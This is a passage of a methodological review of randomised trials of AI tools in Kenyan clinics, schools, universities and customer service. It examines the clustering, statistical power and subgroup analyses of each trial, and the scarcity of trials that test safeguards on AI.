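The closest real counterpart to the second-check alert is AI Consult, a tool in the electronic medical records of Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain. As a clinician fills in a patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the entries and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the tool in 16 facilities between April and July 2025. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, clinicians with a three-year diploma, and gave the tool to 52 of them. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients.

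The trial has three levels (patients, clinicians and facilities), and the researchers randomised clinicians. They ruled out randomising patients because a clinician who used the tool for only some visits could not realistically forget what it had taught them during the others. Most of the variation between facilities can cancel out, as it does when a provider randomises teams within organisations.

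The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to higher-level care or a missed diagnosis. Doctors who did not know the patient's arm judged each case. A mixed-effects logistic model with random intercepts for clinicians and facilities gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13).

Agweyu and colleagues planned for 9,000 patients, enough for 80% power to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. They assumed a design effect of 1.5 and did not state an ICC, but with about 90 patients per clinician, that design effect implies an ICC of 0.5/89, or about 0.006. Halving the failure rate is a lot to expect from an alert. If the true odds ratio was 0.77, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of a significant result.

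### How 2.2% against 2.0% became an odds ratio of 0.77

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The tool looks slightly harmful by the raw odds ratio (1.08) but helpful by the adjusted one.

The most likely explanation is that patients in the two arms were distributed differently across facilities. The Zimmerman facility accounted for 23% of the patients treated with the tool but under 9% of the controls. Pipeline had 585 control patients and 90 treated ones, while Kawangware had 24 controls and 329 treated patients. If failures were more common in the facilities where clinicians with the tool did most of their work, those facilities' higher risk would make the tool look worse in the raw comparison.

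This is an inference, because Agweyu and colleagues do not give failure rates by facility, but a simple example shows that it would be enough. The example below uses real patient numbers and a made-up split of failures between the two kinds of facility.

| Facilities | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with more treated than control patients | 52 of 1,511 (3.4%) | 88 of 3,291 (2.7%) | 0.77 |
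| Eight with more control than treated patients | 42 of 3,143 (1.3%) | 14 of 1,402 (1.0%) | 0.74 |
| All 16 | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 1.08 |

The tool reduces failures by about a quarter in both kinds of facility, yet the totals match the published ones. Differences between clinicians may also have contributed to the gap between the raw and adjusted rates. The statistical model gives each patient of a busy clinician less weight than the raw rates do, so a few busy clinicians in the treatment group with many failures would raise the raw rate more than the adjusted one.

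The researchers randomised clinicians in blocks of four, six or eight, but they do not describe forming the blocks within facilities. Blocking within facilities would probably have prevented much of the imbalance. A provider that randomises teams should form blocks within each organisation. Otherwise, its readers must choose between a raw result and a modelled one that point in opposite directions.

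### What the Kenyan subgroup tests could detect

Agweyu and colleagues had planned to test whether the effect varied with patients' age, condition and visit timing. They added an interaction term to the logistic model for each of these and found no evidence that the effect varied.

With two equal subgroups, these tests would have 80% power only if one subgroup's odds ratio were about 2.6 times the other's. The main confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, gives a standard error for the log odds ratio of (ln 1.08 − ln 0.55)/3.92, or 0.172. The standard error of the difference between the two subgroups' effects would be twice as large, or 0.344. For 80% power, the true difference must be 2.80 times that, or 0.96 on the log scale, and e^0.96 is about 2.6. For example, if the tool halved the odds of failure in one group and raised them by a quarter in the other, the test would fail to detect the difference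 about one time in five.

This calculation slightly overstates the smallest detectable ratio between kinds of patient, because general differences between clinicians partly cancel when the same clinician sees both kinds. Even if they cancelled completely, the smallest detectable ratio would be about 2.2 with 196 failures divided between four groups. The real subgroups were also unequal, which makes detection harder. The table assumes the same failure rate in every group.

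| Subgroups | Patients in the smaller one | Failures expected there | Smallest detectable ratio between the odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 3,553 | 75 | 2.7 |
| Sentinel conditions (such as hypertension) and others | 1,098 | 23 | 4.5 |
| Weekend and weekday visits | 561 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Night and day visits | 356 | 7 | 12 |

The comparison of night and day visits could have detected only an implausibly large difference. The interaction models apparently included no random effect for the difference between patient groups. This omission can cause false positives, but none of the interactions was statistically significant.

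The researchers also estimated the tool's effect in each facility, which was possible because all 16 had patients in both arms. A Bayesian model with a random treatment effect for each facility gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.76. The facilities' log odds ratios had an estimated standard deviation, τ, of 0.22, which the researchers describe as low. If τ is 0.22, about 95% of similar facilities would have odds ratios between 0.49 and 1.17. But the 95% credible interval for τ runs from 0.01, which would mean nearly the same effect everywhere, to 0.67, which would widen the range of odds ratios to 0.20 to 2.8. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 facilities, but some of that agreement comes from the model, which pulls each estimate strongly towards the average because there were only about 12 failures per facility.

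The researchers reported no subgroups of clinicians, who are the tool's users. They recorded each clinician's years since qualification and time at Penda Health and adjusted the main result for both (adjusted odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.07), but did not report whether the tool helped inexperienced clinicians more.

Clinicians often disregarded the tool's red alerts. Expert doctors reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The reviewers judged that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. If novice and expert clinicians differed in how often they heeded red alerts, the tool's effect on their patients would probably differ too.

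Effects were clearer on outcomes closer to the tool's advice. Clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan (odds ratio 1.71, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied nearly the same tool across 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the treatment-plan result came from only 2,000 reviewed visits, so the effect would have to differ about 2.4-fold between two equal subgroups to be detected reliably. The trial had only 33 deaths and hospital admissions in total. Judging by simulations, even detecting a modest average effect on these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

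Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided clustering in a different way at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Doctors on site assessed both versions without knowing which was which. Because each patient has a plan from before and after the feedback, differences between health workers and between clinics cancel out. The design measures the quality of plans but cannot compare the health of treated and untreated patients. Health workers who know that feedback is coming may also write a less careful first draft, which would exaggerate the benefit.

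### An AI tutor with and without guardrails

A school experiment in Turkey comes closest to testing an AI safeguard. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 students four sessions of mathematics practice, each followed by an exam without AI. One group of classrooms practised with a plain GPT-4 chat tool. Another used a version with guardrails, in which GPT-4 had the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The guardrails were meant to prevent students from relying on the AI and learning less. A control group had only books and notes.

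The main analysis covered 44 classrooms (17 control, 13 plain and 14 with guardrails) and 2,848 observations, each for one student in one session. The school had placed students in these classrooms at random. The researchers then used a computer program to assign classrooms to arms, matching classroom characteristics within the limits of the timetable. They ran an ordinary regression with fixed effects for teacher, session, grader and grade level, and clustered the standard errors by classroom.

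| Effect compared with no AI, in points out of 100 | Practice with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat tool | +13.7 | −5.4 |
| Tool with guardrails | +36.1 | −0.4 |

The plain tool appeared to reduce exam scores by 17% from the control classrooms' average of 32 points, and the guardrails appeared to prevent nearly all of that loss.

The harm is less certain than the published result suggested. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reproduced the published estimates from the public data, then applied two methods suited to few clusters, CR2 standard errors and a wild cluster bootstrap. They concluded that the data no longer supported a drop in exam scores. Six of the 13 plain-tool classrooms had teachers with no classroom in any other arm. Because the regression compares classrooms with the same teacher, those six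 provide no direct information about the tool's effect, and the estimate depends on the other seven. The published estimate is 2.42 standard errors from zero, which would just miss significance with six degrees of freedom (p = 0.052), even with the same standard error.

The effect of the guardrails themselves on the exam is the 5.0-point difference between the two tools. This estimate depends on the same few classrooms that used the plain tool. The trial is therefore suggestive evidence that guardrails protect learning, and strong evidence that they improve practice scores.

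Bastani and colleagues also tested the subgroup differences they had preregistered and found little or no support for them. The study had too few classrooms to show that the guardrails work equally well for everybody.

"Generative AI Can Harm Learning" reports that both AI tools, one with guardrails and one without, made practice scores less dispersed, and links this to earlier findings that AI helps the weakest most. Its measure of dispersion, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of each student's share of the total marks. This index falls even when every student gains the same number of points, because the differences between students shrink relative to the average. If the guardrails version had raised every practice score by exactly 36.1 points, the index would have fallen by about 40% even though every student benefited equally. Estimating the interaction between the tool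 and students' previous grades would directly test whether weaker students gained more.

The clearest difference was between kinds of problem. The researchers asked the plain tool each of the 57 practice problems ten times. On average, it was right 51% of the time and made a logical error 42% of the time. They then estimated how each tool's effect varied with the plain tool's error rate on each problem. Assuming the plain tool makes no arithmetic errors, their coefficients imply the following effects at the two extremes.

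| Effect compared with no AI, in points out of 100 | Plain tool always right | Plain tool always makes a logical error |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, plain tool | +36.2 | −8.6 |
| Practice, with guardrails | +33.7 | +35.9 |
| Exam, plain tool | −3.5 | −6.4 |
| Exam, with guardrails | +2.9 | −5.7 |

During practice, the guardrails made almost no difference where the plain tool was reliable and raised scores by about 44 points where it always failed, as expected given that the guarded version had the solutions. On the exam, the guardrails' advantage instead fell from about six points where the plain tool was reliable to less than one where it always failed. This is consistent with students learning least when they could copy correct answers, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish it.

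The standard errors are also probably too small for this comparison. Students in every classroom of a grade worked on the same problems, so the peculiarities of a problem affect results in all of those classrooms. Clustering by classroom does not account for this correlation between classrooms. For a modifier that describes problems, the independent units are the 57 problems.

### Instructor-designed AI at 19 universities

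In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, such as tutors, simulated clients and guides to the course material. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, where a class is one instructor teaching one course. The researchers grouped classes by subject and level, mostly in twos and threes, and randomly chose which would use their tools immediately and which would wait a term. The trial tests access to AI, although many instructors built in protections such as withholding answers.

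The analysis compares each class with its own results in earlier terms, using fixed effects for class and term and CR2 standard errors clustered by class and term. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the student-level analysis (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 in the class-level analysis (0.02 to 0.51).

The student-level and class-level analyses both count every student equally, because the researchers weighted the class-level analysis by enrolment. The gap between 0.32 and 0.26 therefore does not show that the choice between averaging over students and averaging over classes mattered. One difference is that the student-level data leave out students in the AI classes who refused to share their scores, while the class-level averages include them. On average, 79% of students consented. If weaker students were more likely to refuse, their absence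 would raise the apparent effect. The gap may also be due to chance, since it is only about half of either standard error.

Li, Bray and colleagues say that the trial lacks the power to distinguish between settings or between kinds of tool. Comparing effects in two groups of roughly equal size, such as the sample's 30 undergraduate and 25 graduate classes, would double the standard error from 0.13 to 0.26. The effects would have to differ by about 0.7 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect, to be detected reliably. A significant difference would also be hard to interpret, because instructors built different tools. If graduate students gained more, it could be because they respond better to AI or because their instructors designed better tools.

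### Assigning workers, sessions and pairs

Other experiments assigned smaller units than classes or organisations, which can make subgroup comparisons more precise.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba randomised 647 customer service workers. An AI agent handled standard enquiries for the 302 treated workers, who supervised it, took over when it struggled, and still handled all other enquiries themselves. Control workers handled all enquiries without the agent. The researchers analysed 680,676 chats by comparing each worker's daily averages before and after the agent was introduced, with standard errors clustered by worker.

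Across all chats, the agent had no significant effect on customers' ratings, but this average combined two opposite effects. On a five-point scale, ratings fell by 0.412 for chats that the agent was eligible to handle (p < 0.001) and rose by 0.091 for the rest (p < 0.01), apparently because workers had more attention to spare. The differential effect is therefore −0.503 points. Wang, Zhu and colleagues do not test it directly, but their p-values imply standard errors of at most 0.125 and 0.035 for the two estimates. However the estimates are correlated, the standard error of their difference cannot exceed the sum, 0.16. The difference is therefore at least 3.1 standard errors from zero and unlikely to be due to chance.

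This comparison is fair because Alibaba classified chats as eligible or ineligible in both arms. The paper's results by type of escalation are weaker evidence. Ratings were 0.928 points lower than in matched control chats when an algorithm called in the worker because the customer was frustrated, but no lower when the agent met a technical problem. Control chats have no escalation type, so the researchers matched on other characteristics. Chats selected because the customer was frustrated would get low ratings even if the agent had done nothing wrong, which is the usual problem with subgroups defined after assignment. The experiment also does not measure the effect of supervision, because every chat that the agent handled had a supervisor.

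The same limitation applies to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025). This trial randomised 165 students in five British schools to written hints or live tutoring, then randomised each tutoring session to a human tutor or to Google's LearnLM model. Human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and approved 76% unchanged or with a tiny edit. Students had a 66.2% chance of solving the first problem on the next topic after a session with LearnLM, compared with 60.7% after one with a human tutor. The 95% credible interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points.

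Randomising sessions lets the same student experience both kinds of tutor, so stable differences between students largely cancel. But the interval implies that comparing two equal subgroups would reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, and the main text reports no subgroup tests. Some tutors said they learned new techniques from LearnLM, and they may have used these in their own sessions.

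*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes trials in English schools that randomised individual students to an AI revision tool called Medly. Each class could include students from both arms, so this design can estimate how the effect varies between classes.

An experiment at the retailer Gap shows how easily a trial can lose this advantage. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested rules and training for using Microsoft's Copilot, which all 388 participants already had. They randomised 194 pairs of employees. Treated pairs had to discuss a plan aloud and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript, while control pairs worked as they liked. Later, treated participants learned to use AI as a "thought partner", and the others received ordinary software training.

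Documents from treated pairs scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for control pairs, but all the control pairs took part in the morning and all the treated pairs in the afternoon. The researchers adjusted for similarity within pairs (ICC = 0.14). However, the session is a further level of clustering with only one cluster per arm, so no statistical correction can separate the effect of the rules from other differences between the sessions. Farach and colleagues reasonably argue that afternoon fatigue could not explain so large a gap, but sessions can also differ in their trainers and technical problems, and many treated pairs could not connect with each other at all.

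Attrition also differed between the arms, with 27% of treated pairs producing no document, compared with 4% of control pairs. The researchers compared treated pairs that followed the protocol with those that did not, and rightly called the results descriptive because these groups, too, formed after assignment.

### Trials of access to AI

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether less skilled users benefit more from AI, using a tool that suggests replies to human tutors while they teach. According to J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, 66% of students whose tutors had the tool passed a short test after the lesson, compared with 62% of students whose tutors did not. The gain was nine percentage points among students of lower-rated tutors, and the tool was also especially helpful for students of less experienced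 tutors. These results fit the expectation that novices gain more from assistance, but a nine-point gain in one group is not a test of the difference between groups.

Low use can limit what any such trial reveals, because a subgroup that rarely opens a tool will appear not to benefit from a safeguard inside it. In *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a two-year cluster-randomised trial of the Khanmigo tutor in Tennessee, 96% of students tried the tool at least once. But the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The learning gains resembled those from the same practice platform without AI.

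### How few trials test safeguards on AI

Sorting the trials by what their comparisons isolate leaves very few tests of a safeguard placed on an AI.

| Trial | Unit assigned | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians | AI as a safeguard |
| Abaluck and colleagues | None (two plans for each patient) | AI as a safeguard |
| Bastani and colleagues | Classrooms | Guardrails on an AI tutor, and access to AI |
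| Farach and colleagues | Pairs, in two sessions | Rules and training for using AI |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Workers | Access to a supervised AI agent |
| LearnLM Team | Students, then sessions | A supervised AI tutor instead of a human one |
| Li, Bray and colleagues | Classes | Access to instructor-designed AI |

Only Bastani and colleagues assigned whole groups to versions of an AI product with and without a protection. Farach and colleagues assigned rules and training to improve people's work, not to prevent harm. None of these trials assigned content filters, warnings about AI output, protections for young users or safety training to whole organisations, and none tested whether a safeguard on an AI helps novices more than experts. Other trials may well exist, including unpublished ones inside companies, but there appears to be very little published evidence on how the effects of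 AI safeguards differ between user groups.
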